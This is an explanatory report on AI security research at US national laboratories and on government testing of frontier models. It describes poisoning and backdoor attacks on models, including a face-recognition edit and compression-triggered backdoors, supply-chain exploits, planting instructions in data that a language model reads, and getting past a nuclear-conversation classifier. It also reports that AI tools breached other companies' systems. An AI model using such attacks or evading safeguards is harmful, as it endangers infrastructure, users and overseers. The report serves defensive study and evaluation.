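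An assessor would be more likely to find the problem under another dimension. Testing the model on its real task would reveal the problem but might not lower the performance score, which reflects how well people understand a model's failures. Transparency is more promising because its definition includes a user's ability to understand a system's intent. But Steinmetz and colleagues say that some tasks would require insight into a model's inner workings that researchers may not yet be able to gain.

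### Sandia's older standard for simulations

Sandia had graded evidence in a similar way for physics simulations. In 2007 its researchers William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which the TCMM paper cites. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) explains how Sandia was adapting the PCMM to machine learning.

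Acquesta treats credibility as the foundation. A model is credible if good technical evidence supports its predictions, and credibility helps make it trustworthy. Trust comes last and is a state of the decision-maker. She warns that people may trust a model that nobody has shown to be credible.

The PCMM covers six kinds of evidence, and the level a simulation needs depends on its intended use. The levels for uncertainty are roughly as follows.

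| Level | Use of the simulation | Evidence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early studies with little at stake | Judgment only |
| 1 | Help with a design | Calculations that mix random variation with lack of knowledge |
| 2 | Help in qualifying a high-consequence system | Separate treatment of the two, and some peer review |
| 3 | Decisions such as certification | Comprehensive treatment, no significant assumptions, and independent peer review |

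Random variation and lack of knowledge need different treatment. If an engineer doesn't know exactly how strong a bolt is because bolts vary, more tests will show her the range but won't narrow it. If she doesn't know because nobody has tested that type of bolt, more tests will help.

The TCMM is looser because it sets no required level for high-consequence tasks and doesn't require independent review for a high score. Developers can use it to score their own systems, so customers would do well to ask who did the scoring.

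Two of the PCMM's six kinds of evidence, comparing predictions with real results and estimating uncertainty, carry over to machine learning fairly easily. Other parts need more work. For example, researchers can check whether a simulation solves its equations correctly, but a machine learning model has no equations to start from. Acquesta's version adds evidence about the training data and the effectiveness of methods for explaining the model.

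She illustrates the difficulty with a model of an epidemic. The usual equations describe how infection spreads but may leave out something important, such as the effect of a quarantine. A neural network can learn a correction from the data. If *x* is the state of the epidemic, the combined model is

*dx/dt = f(x) + N(x)*

where *f* stands for the usual equations and *N* is the neural network. The correction can make the model more accurate, but it brings new sources of uncertainty, including the network's design and its learned values. A mathematical theorem guarantees that some network could represent the missing part, but not that training will find it.

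Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes a project that uses PCMM to judge machine learning predictions for nuclear deterrence. Experiments in that field are expensive, so the researchers have few results to compare with the predictions.

### Describing the attacker first

Philip Kegelmeyer of Sandia began formally studying attacks on machine learning in 2013, after years of breaking his own models by accident. By 2015 he and his colleagues had shown that an attacker could lower a model's accuracy without being detected by changing some of the labels in its training data.

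Kegelmeyer (2023) argued in a Sandia talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that researchers should specify an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy before they study the attack. He thought most early research on evasion failed to do this properly, because it assumed an attacker who knew everything about a model and could change any pixel in an image by any amount, as long as nobody noticed.

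His example of a realistic attack came from researchers outside Sandia. An attacker wants doctors to diagnose a particular patient with lung cancer. The attacker knows what normal and cancerous scans look like and can plant malicious software on the hospital's network. The software intercepts the patient's scan and uses AI to add a convincing tumor. With the attack described this way, the hospital can see that it could protect its network or authenticate the scans, even if it could do nothing about the AI that adds the tumor.

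In another of Kegelmeyer's examples, researchers edited the internal values of a face recognition model so that it identified new photographs of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51 percent of the time. The model was still 99.35 percent accurate overall, so an ordinary test of overall accuracy would probably have missed the change.

He also argued that making a model easier to explain can make it easier to attack. For example, a military system might sort vehicles into five classes and give each class a score.

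| Class | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Enemy truck | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Friendly tank | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Friendly truck | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| School bus | 0.00 | 0.20 |

If the system reports only its top answer, it labels both vehicles "enemy tank." A soldier would want to know that the second might be a school bus. But the detailed scores also help an attacker reconstruct the secret photographs used to train the system. He can submit an image, make small changes and keep the ones that raise the score for "enemy tank," until the picture begins to resemble the training images.

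This is a problem for the TCMM, in which the assessor scores transparency and security independently, because a change that raises one could weaken the other. The conflict is less serious if the developers can show the full scores only to trusted users, but a captured vehicle might give the enemy the same access a soldier has.

Kegelmeyer called his suggestions for defense "distressingly shallow." They included spending 1 percent of a project's initial budget on describing the attacker and insisting that suppliers provide the training data and full access to the model. He also advised customers to inspect what they received, but said there were few tools for doing so. Eugenio (2024) gave almost the same list a year later in a Sandia seminar on adversarial machine learning.

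### Why an attacker might just break in

Kegelmeyer and his Sandia colleagues Smith and Ingram both draw on an earlier argument by outside researchers that real attackers seldom use the mathematical methods common in academic papers. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), Smith and Ingram conclude that an attacker who already has access to a system will often find an ordinary cyberattack on its AI component more practical. For example, the attacker could replace the model instead of calculating a change to every pixel of an image.

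Their survey covers weaknesses in models, data, software, hardware, and the environment in which a model runs. For example, many developers share models in a format called Pickle, which can hide code that runs when someone opens the file. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and a year later people were still finding ones that exploited this weakness.

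Attackers can also target the software used to build models. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public library of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a common machine learning framework. Because the standard installation program gave priority to the public library, people who tried to install the real component got the malicious one, which stole usernames and files from their computers.

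Updates don't always solve the problem. Keras, another framework, added a safe mode to stop model files from running hidden code, but it still loaded files in its older format without that protection. An attacker could therefore bypass the safe mode by saving a malicious file in the older format.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can also exploit compression by designing a model to behave normally until someone reduces the precision of its numbers to make it smaller. A laboratory might test the original, find nothing wrong, and then install a compressed version with the backdoor active. This is a stronger reason to test the compressed model than the changes in robustness that Oak Ridge and Livermore measured, because the attacker is counting on the compression.

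Smith and Ingram treat agents mainly as systems an attacker could exploit. If an agent can run commands on a database or computer, an attacker may be able to run them too by sending it a malicious request, so they recommend limiting the automation. That would also reduce the damage a misaligned agent could do, but they don't discuss agents that cause harm without an attacker.

The survey collects examples and doesn't measure how often each kind of attack occurs, so it can't show how laboratories should divide their effort. Evasion also remains important for attackers who can't break in. One of Kegelmeyer's examples was a sweater whose pattern hides its wearer from a detection system. Anyone could wear it past a camera without accessing the network.

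### AI for the grid, and tests of that AI

Sandia leads four projects in AI-FORTS, a program of the Energy Department's CESER office. The program supports both the use of AI to defend energy systems and the protection of the AI itself. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, the projects have these goals:

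| Project | Goal | Main category |
|---|---|---|
| CyPhyAI | Analyze data from computers and physical equipment, then recommend or carry out a response to an attack | AI for security |
| CALYPSO | Detect attacks, explain their causes and show operators how confident the system is | AI for security |
| STAISYS | Test how AI in emulated energy systems performs under simulated cyberattacks | Security of AI |
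| GANDALF | Use language models to find anomalies in grid data, and measure their hallucinations | AI for security, with some assurance |

Of these projects, STAISYS is the most similar to Livermore's Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds. Its team plans to develop realistic descriptions of attackers, as Kegelmeyer recommended, and to run enough experiments to estimate each attack's effects and the uncertainty of those estimates. The other projects will mostly produce tools that need this kind of testing.

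Sandia's grid research also includes agents meant to decide how much electricity demand to cut in an emergency. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their designers will have to choose the reward carefully, as the example of the quiet alarms shows.

### C2E2: finding an attack on the grid

Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2) is a Sandia project that uses language models to detect and locate attacks on the grid. CESER began funding it in 2024. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) places it within AI-FORTS, although it isn't among the four projects on Sandia's list. Sandia says GANDALF will build on it.

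Georgios Fragkos, who leads the team, had already helped develop a neural network that could detect both physical damage and cyberattacks. But it couldn't locate them, and operators need the location to know which equipment to disconnect. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* explains that sophisticated attacks were also hard to detect because they kept measurements within normal ranges. A voltage might look suspicious only when compared with the voltage at the other end of the line.

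Fragkos spent two months collecting, cleaning and organizing data so that a model could find such patterns. The resulting system detected threats with 85 percent accuracy. Preparing the data took about 90 percent of the time, so the team decided to automate it.

In the new system, the researchers give a language model a written description of the grid, including its components, their locations and connections, and data from both the physical equipment and the computer network. The language model turns this information into a clean dataset, which a second machine learning model uses to detect and locate threats. Training takes a couple of hours, and Sandia reports an accuracy of 95 percent.

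That would reduce the number of errors by two-thirds. It isn't clear, however, whether the 95 percent refers only to detecting an attack or also to locating it. The difference matters because a system could detect an attack but send engineers to the wrong substation. The Energy Department says the figure covers both, while Sandia Lab News gives a single figure without defining it.

Accuracy can also be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose a utility checks 100,000 sets of readings, of which 100 come from attacks. A system that correctly classifies 95 percent of both the attack and the normal readings would catch 95 attacks. It would also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. C2E2 may do much better if most of its errors are missed attacks, or if it combines several readings before raising an alarm. A utility would need to know the rates of missed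 attacks and false alarms separately.

Fragkos says hallucinations remain an unsolved problem. The language model might invent a measurement or misread one, and the second model would then work from false data. The team's next step is to make such errors visible and measurable, and Fragkos hopes to test the system with a utility after that.

Another Sandia team has a method that might help, which checks a language model's answers against knowledge graphs, or structured collections of facts. Sandia filed a patent application for it in February 2025. If the graph recorded that a power line connected substations A and B, the program could reject a claim that the line went to C. The method would be less useful for catching an invented voltage that was physically possible.

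An attacker could exploit the same weakness. C2E2's language model takes in data from a network that may already be under attack, so an intruder might plant false readings or written instructions in that data. Attackers will have more reason to do this if C2E2 works well as a security tool. The published plans for C2E2 discuss accidental errors but not this kind of attack.

### Pacific Northwest's broad idea of assurance

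PNNL defines assurance broadly, covering both design flaws and malicious acts. This makes sense for a system in use, because if a faulty sensor leads the model to give a dangerous answer, the operator needs protection whether the sensor broke or someone sabotaged it.

PNNL considers it critical to reveal the reasoning behind a model's decisions. Some of its researchers use geometry and topology, the mathematics of shape, to study how neural networks behave and make them easier to interpret. Kegelmeyer emphasizes a different concern, that explanations can help attackers. A lab can address both by letting the people who test a model see more of its workings than the people who use it do.

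PNNL names three interactive tools, CrossCheck, ESTEEM and ErrFilter, which it says help researchers build robust models that work beyond their original data and help people reason about very large, changing collections of data in many languages. The reference to languages suggests the tools are at least partly for examining models that analyze text. PNNL's overview doesn't explain how each tool works or report any results, so readers can't tell from it whether the tools would detect a deliberate attack.

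PNNL scientists have also built a generative AI system for cyber defense, according to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026).

In 2023 nine PNNL researchers commented on a NIST white paper about adversarial machine learning, urging NIST to broaden its terminology to cover secure AI as a whole. Luke Richards, a data scientist and first author of the comments, argued in PNNL's *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards* (2023) that shared definitions could provide a foundation for testing. If one laboratory uses "robust" to mean resistant to attack and another uses it to mean reliable in bad weather, a customer can't compare their results. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy still focused on adversaries.

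Richards and his colleague Marisa DeCillis also took part in a June 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which led to an October report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*. According to PNNL (2024), Richards helped write the technical details about the risks of using AI in both a company's office computers and the systems that control its equipment. He warned that information could leak between them. For example, an AI assistant with access to both might answer an office worker's question with details of how to operate a circuit breaker, which an intruder in the office network could then read.

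DeCillis was struck by how hard it would be for small organizations to protect their AI. A large electric company can hire specialists, but a small rural one may have to train its existing IT staff. That would also limit the use of a scorecard like Sandia's, because the assessor must understand the system well enough to know what evidence is missing.

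## What part do the laboratories play in testing commercial frontier models?

The national laboratories help the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangers to national security. The laboratories have weapons specialists, classified computers and staff with security clearances, which CAISI mostly lacks. Much of the testing is secret, so the public record consists largely of announcements. The main exception is a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The AI company Anthropic developed it with the NNSA and published test figures for it.

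### Why CAISI needs the laboratories

When testers ask a chatbot about weapon design, someone has to judge whether its answers are correct, because only correct answers are dangerous. For nuclear weapons, much of the knowledge needed to do this is secret, which makes it hard for AI companies to test their own models. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024 for this reason, according to the company's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

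A tester's questions can be as sensitive as the model's answers, because a specialist who keeps asking about one step in a process reveals to anyone reading the log that the step matters. The testing therefore has to happen on a secure computer. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the Energy Department already had Top Secret servers from Amazon's cloud business, and the NNSA used them to test successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

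CAISI also gets only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). That would hardly pay for its own experts on weapons, disease and the power grid.

The Departments of Energy and Commerce signed an agreement to cooperate in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) explicitly includes the NNSA, so it covers the department's weapons work as well as its science. It allows the laboratories to give the institute technical support, according to ExecutiveGov's *Energy, Commerce Departments Partner on R&D for Safe AI Use*. The planned work included assessing risks to energy security and critical infrastructure.

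### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate research and testing across the government. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten national laboratories that joined: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The other founding members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

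Taskforce members contribute specialists, equipment and other resources. They work together to develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming exercises. The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST doesn't say which laboratory works on which subject or how many people each sends.

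Pacific Northwest's two representatives on the taskforce are Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI, and Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist. In an article by PNNL (2024), Baweja said the taskforce lets safety experts evaluate models before companies deploy them and work out whether people could use them for harmful activities.

A psychologist is a sensible choice, because the danger depends on what a person can do with a model's help. Evaluators call this help **uplift**. In the simplest kind of experiment,

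*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it*

For example, 40 novices might attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Twenty can use the internet, and the other twenty can use the internet and the model. If 6 people succeed in the first group and 9 in the second, the uplift is 45 percent minus 30 percent, or 15 percentage points. The difference is only three people, which could easily be chance. The harmless procedure also has to be about as hard as the dangerous one, and only someone who knows the dangerous one can judge that. CAISI is still working on the method, and on 24 November 2026 it asked for comments by 22 February on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

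### The biosafety pilot

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In response, a joint team from Sandia and Livermore red-teamed a language model on biosafety in a pilot exercise with the AI Safety Institute. The exercise probably took place before June 2025, when the institute was renamed.

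Sandia National Laboratories calls the pilot successful, which seems to mean that the team managed to carry it out, whatever it showed about the model's safety. Sandia doesn't name the model, describe the test or give any results.

The laboratories have good reasons to keep the prompts and answers secret, since a list of questions that a model answered too well would help people who want to cause harm. But they could safely publish how many specialists took part, how long they worked and whether two of them usually gave the same answer the same grade. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the pilot was a serious measurement or a practice run. A practice run would still have been worthwhile, because two laboratories and an agency in another department had to agree on how to share a model and sensitive knowledge.

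### A filter for nuclear conversations

The NNSA began its work with Anthropic by red-teaming Claude for a year in a secure environment to find out whether the model could make nuclear proliferation easier. Anthropic's account doesn't include the findings. The NNSA and Anthropic then developed a classifier that separates concerning conversations from harmless ones.

Neither side could simply show the other its data. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in several steps:

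1. The NNSA used its red teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic invented hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
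4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

Those three figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning. All the mistakes were failures to flag concerning prompts. They made up 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. Anthropic's announcement gives only percentages, but the counts below would produce all three.

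| Type of prompt | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a 43 percent chance of flagging none of the 85. Almost all real users are also harmless, unlike the test set, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real threats, as with Sandia's detector for attacks on the grid. Anthropic suggested that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions, but this test couldn't show that.

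When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it raised some false alarms, flagging conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second program, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. Some false alarms from the first filter are acceptable if a more careful check follows.

There was also some evidence that the filter caught concerning prompts. It flagged those that Anthropic's red teamers deliberately sent to Claude, not knowing the filter was running. But a person who wanted to build a weapon would try to look like a student or a reactor engineer. A better test would count how often people who know about the filter can get past it, perhaps with help from an automated search like Oak Ridge's Photon. The filter may also miss some prompts in ways no outsider can measure, because the NNSA could share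 only warning signs that were safe to reveal to a private company.

Briefly's summary includes a more basic objection, that a country can build a nuclear bomb without a chatbot. The original science is about 80 years old, and North Korea built its bomb without AI. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot would help a government much. Whether one could save a less capable group some time is still a question for people who know where such projects usually get stuck.

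Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

### CAISI's agreements with the companies

The laboratories can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for joint research and for tests before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models.

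Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. When the ordinary version refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, testers have little evidence of whether it lacks the information or would reveal it if jailbroken. Testing the version without safeguards shows what a successful jailbreak would release. Testers still need the ordinary version to find out how hard that jailbreak would be.

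The agreements allow tests in classified environments, where the laboratories are most useful. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. But the announcement doesn't name the laboratories, so it is impossible to say how many of the 40 evaluations involved them.

CAISI also draws on expertise from outside the laboratories. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. DualChem is a set of 600 questions about realistic chemistry tasks that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and that the best was about 67 percent accurate. Even when models recognized that a question might be dangerous, they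 usually answered it.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale recruited the experts who wrote and checked the questions. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. A company can evidently do this work when the questions are unclassified, but the work would be much harder for nuclear weapons, where even the correct answers may be secret.

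### The laboratories' role in late 2026

The newest government tests focus on hacking, and the NSA has the leading role. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to selected partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

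The order gives NIST's director an advisory role but doesn't mention the Energy Department or its laboratories. They could still take part, since the order calls for coordination with other agencies "as appropriate." The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI and TRAINS continue to handle nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

On 3 August the administration said it had settled the details of the tests. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House didn't explain what the tests would measure or how it would report the results, and the framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

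CAISI had become less stable. It had no permanent director in November, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that politics could affect its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on methods, such as the draft on uplift, but the public is now less likely to learn the result when a laboratory helps CAISI test a model.

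*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more formal role for the laboratories. Together with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies, they would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. The system would be modeled on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear facilities, in which more hazardous buildings need stronger protection. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which could include some forms of misalignment. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check the safeguards. The laboratories now advise on tests that developers can decline, but under this proposal they would help write rules for every developer.

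### Can a partner be a fair tester?

The laboratories also use the models that the government tests. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. OpenAI has also signed a broader agreement with the Energy Department (AiNews, *OpenAI and U.S. Department of Energy Formalize AI Collaboration*). The agreement builds on the laboratories' existing uses of frontier models, including for evaluation in the biosciences, and supports the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

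One objection to laboratories testing commercial models is that they may be too lenient with companies they depend on. Suppose a laboratory's physicists use a company's model every day and expect early access to the next one. If the laboratory's biologists find that the new model gives dangerous help, a harsh report could delay the release and annoy the company. Without falsifying anything, the biologists might still favor the company by testing for two weeks instead of four, or by describing a borderline answer as unhelpful to an attacker.

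The relationship between the Energy and Commerce departments has changed in a similar direction. Their 2024 agreement was about AI safety. In August 2026, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science signed another agreement, for the Genesis Mission, on using AI to speed up research. The second agreement gives both departments another reason to want the technology to succeed, though it doesn't necessarily weaken the first.

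The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends federally funded research centers as outside assessors, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers for money. The centers it names, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the Defense Department. But nearly all the national laboratories are also federally funded research centers, so the argument applies to them too.

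That answer is only partial, because a laboratory can depend on a company's model without taking the company's money. The Federation's complaint about the NSA also applies, though less strongly, to the nuclear classifier. The NNSA wrote the list of warning signs and then judged whether the classifier had followed it, and Anthropic published the results for its own product.

Partnership does have an advantage for testing. OpenAI prefers trials with working scientists to isolated benchmarks because the trials show where AI helps and where it doesn't. A chemist who has used a model for a year will probably know which of its confident answers to distrust, which is useful in a safety test. The laboratories could keep this advantage and reduce the conflict of interest by having different people run the tests and manage the partnership. CAISI could also send a model to a laboratory that doesn't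 use it, although that gets harder as companies sign agreements with the whole department.

### Security concerns about the partnerships

Partnerships with AI companies also give spies more ways in. This is the main concern in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that published it.

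Classified nuclear weapons systems run on networks with no outside connection, though Wentz notes that even these aren't immune to attack. Unclassified systems are more exposed. If a laboratory and a company train models and store data on them, a thief looking for a commercial model could also find information related to nuclear work. As the laboratories strengthen their own defenses, attackers have more reason to target a partner with weaker ones. Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

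Wentz also worries that if a foreign intelligence service broke in only to steal a model, American officials could mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully. The prospect of such a response might also deter some attackers. Wentz doesn't cite a case in which an AI partnership led to a breach at a laboratory, so the risk of escalation is plausible but not documented.

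Models without safeguards deserve particular care, because anyone who steals a laboratory's test copy can use it without a jailbreak. A classified computer is the obvious place to keep the copy, but this makes it harder for university researchers to check the laboratory's work.

Wentz still supports the partnerships. They let the laboratories use AI to look for faults in the nuclear stockpile and to detect intruders, and he thinks good security could protect these benefits. He recommends renewing the law that encourages companies and agencies to share information about cyber threats, and treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure to give them more federal protection. He also wants strict identity checks for the proposed American Science Cloud, which would share laboratory data with universities and companies, and he wants the most sensitive data kept at the laboratories.

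## Who pays for the work, and how does that shape it?

The national laboratories pay for AI security research with their own discretionary funds and with money from Energy Department offices and other federal agencies. Official documents often name a project's sponsor but seldom give the amount. The largest published figures cover AI as a whole, and most of that money goes to work unrelated to security.

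### Money a laboratory can spend as it chooses

Oak Ridge's LDRD program funded Lantern, the laboratory's workbench for attacking one image at a time. Young and colleagues credit no other sponsor in their acknowledgements, so Oak Ridge didn't have to find a customer for the tool before work began.

Customers also fund LDRD indirectly. A laboratory raises the fund through a charge on its other work, so an agency that pays for one project contributes a little to research it never ordered. Lantern also depends on an open-source library of attacks that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, partly funded.

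LDRD often pays for the early stages of work that a department office later funds. Researchers with LDRD money don't answer to outside customers, but they still have to persuade the laboratory to support their work. Sandia National Laboratories reports that its projects in AI-FORTS, the program for AI in energy systems, build partly on LDRD research into vulnerabilities. That research was part of a laboratory campaign on resilient energy systems, so Sandia's managers had already chosen the general subject.

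### Offices of the Energy Department

CESER, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, is the best-documented sponsor. It funds the four AI-FORTS projects that Sandia leads, though Sandia's August 2026 announcement gives no amounts. Even with an exact budget, it would be hard to tell how much goes to AI security, because only one of the four projects, STAISYS, is mainly about securing the AI itself.

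CESER also launched the Mjölnir testbed with Livermore. CESER very likely paid for at least part of the work, but the Department of Energy's account of the joint launch doesn't include the cost or how the two shared it.

The NNSA's spending is harder to trace. LLNL describes AI as a core capability that supports the agency's mission, with an emphasis on trust and validation. The projects it highlights use AI to inspect 3D-printed parts, manage programs on supercomputers and help design flight test vehicles, but none is about attacks on AI. The NNSA did build the nuclear classifier with Anthropic, but that joint project doesn't show how much the agency pays laboratories for AI security research. The agency may also sponsor work that it can't announce, since the weaknesses of a model used near a weapons program are unlikely to be published.

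### Partners who may not have paid

When Oak Ridge National Laboratory launched CAISER, it named the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate as partners. Colonel Fred Garcia, the head of the Air Force directorate, said he was excited to join a "new research venture," and Under Secretary Dimitri Kusnezov of Homeland Security said he expected the center to help his department understand future threats.

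Neither man mentioned money, nor did the laboratory. A partner can contribute data, staff time or a list of problems without paying anything, so it is unknown whether either agency helped fund the center. The Navy's role in Oak Ridge's cyber range competitions was clearer because it commissioned them.

### The Genesis Mission's $293 million

The largest published sum that includes AI security comes from the Genesis Mission, the program to speed up research with AI. On 17 March 2026 the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for a share of $293.76 million. The detailed call for applications, the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), covers subjects from critical minerals to nuclear fusion. It has 21 topics and 99 focus areas, according to the department's *Informational Webinar* (2026). Three of the focus areas are about protecting AI from attack.

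CESER's announcement of Mjölnir counts AI security among the Genesis Mission's 26 national challenges, but none of the 26 in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about AI security. The department's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) explains the difference. The RFA's topics 1 to 17 come from the list of challenges, and topics 18 to 21 are needs that cut across the whole mission. AI security is topic 20, "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows."

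The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a longer list written by more than 15 agencies, has no AI security challenge either. The closest title is "Software Understanding for National Security." The lists treat AI mainly as a tool for solving other problems, such as designing a reactor or finding a new alloy. The call for applications treats security as a way to protect that investment and keep researchers from reaching false conclusions.

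Topic 20 asks for three kinds of tool:

- AI that searches scientific models for weaknesses, then makes them harder to attack without losing too much accuracy
- methods that verify where data came from and detect malicious changes in very large datasets
- systems that notice an attack on a model during training or use, and limit the damage

For example, a laboratory might train a model on data from a million alloys to find one that withstands extreme heat. If an attacker secretly lowered the recorded melting points of the 200 best candidates, the model could steer researchers away from that whole family of alloys. They would lose months without seeing an obvious error. A tool of the second kind would compare the data with a trusted earlier copy, and one of the third kind might detect a shift in the model's predictions during training.

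All three focus areas assume an attacker and belong to the Office of Science's program for advanced computing. Neither CESER nor the NNSA is among the six offices taking part in the call. The NNSA handles the "security-focused" challenges through a separate mechanism. Those challenges concern nuclear security, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material, so their funding shouldn't count as AI security spending either.

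### Who won the awards?

The Department of Energy chose 278 Genesis Mission projects on 22 July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw an offer.

The Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) gives titles but not topics. Judging by the titles, about eight projects concern AI security.

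| Lead institution | Subject |
|---|---|
| University of Arizona | PARSE: using physics to make scientific AI more robust against attack |
| Argonne National Laboratory | SPOTTER-AI: tracing threats through the history of scientific data |
| University of Hawaii | STRATOS: security and trust in time-critical scientific operations |
| University of Arkansas | Robustness of AI models in power grids |
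| North Carolina State University | AI agents that defend scientific workflows run by agents |
| University of North Dakota | Robustness of AI models for batteries and energy science |
| Old Dominion University | Physics-based checks on scientific workflows as they run |
| University of Texas at Arlington | Trust in AI that works with EPICS, software for controlling large scientific instruments |

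The count is approximate because some projects are hard to classify. Berkeley Lab, a partner on PARSE, confirms that the department selected that project under the cybersecurity topic, but a Purdue University project on the provenance of scientific models only might belong. An October update to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) also shows that the department has announced more projects since July.

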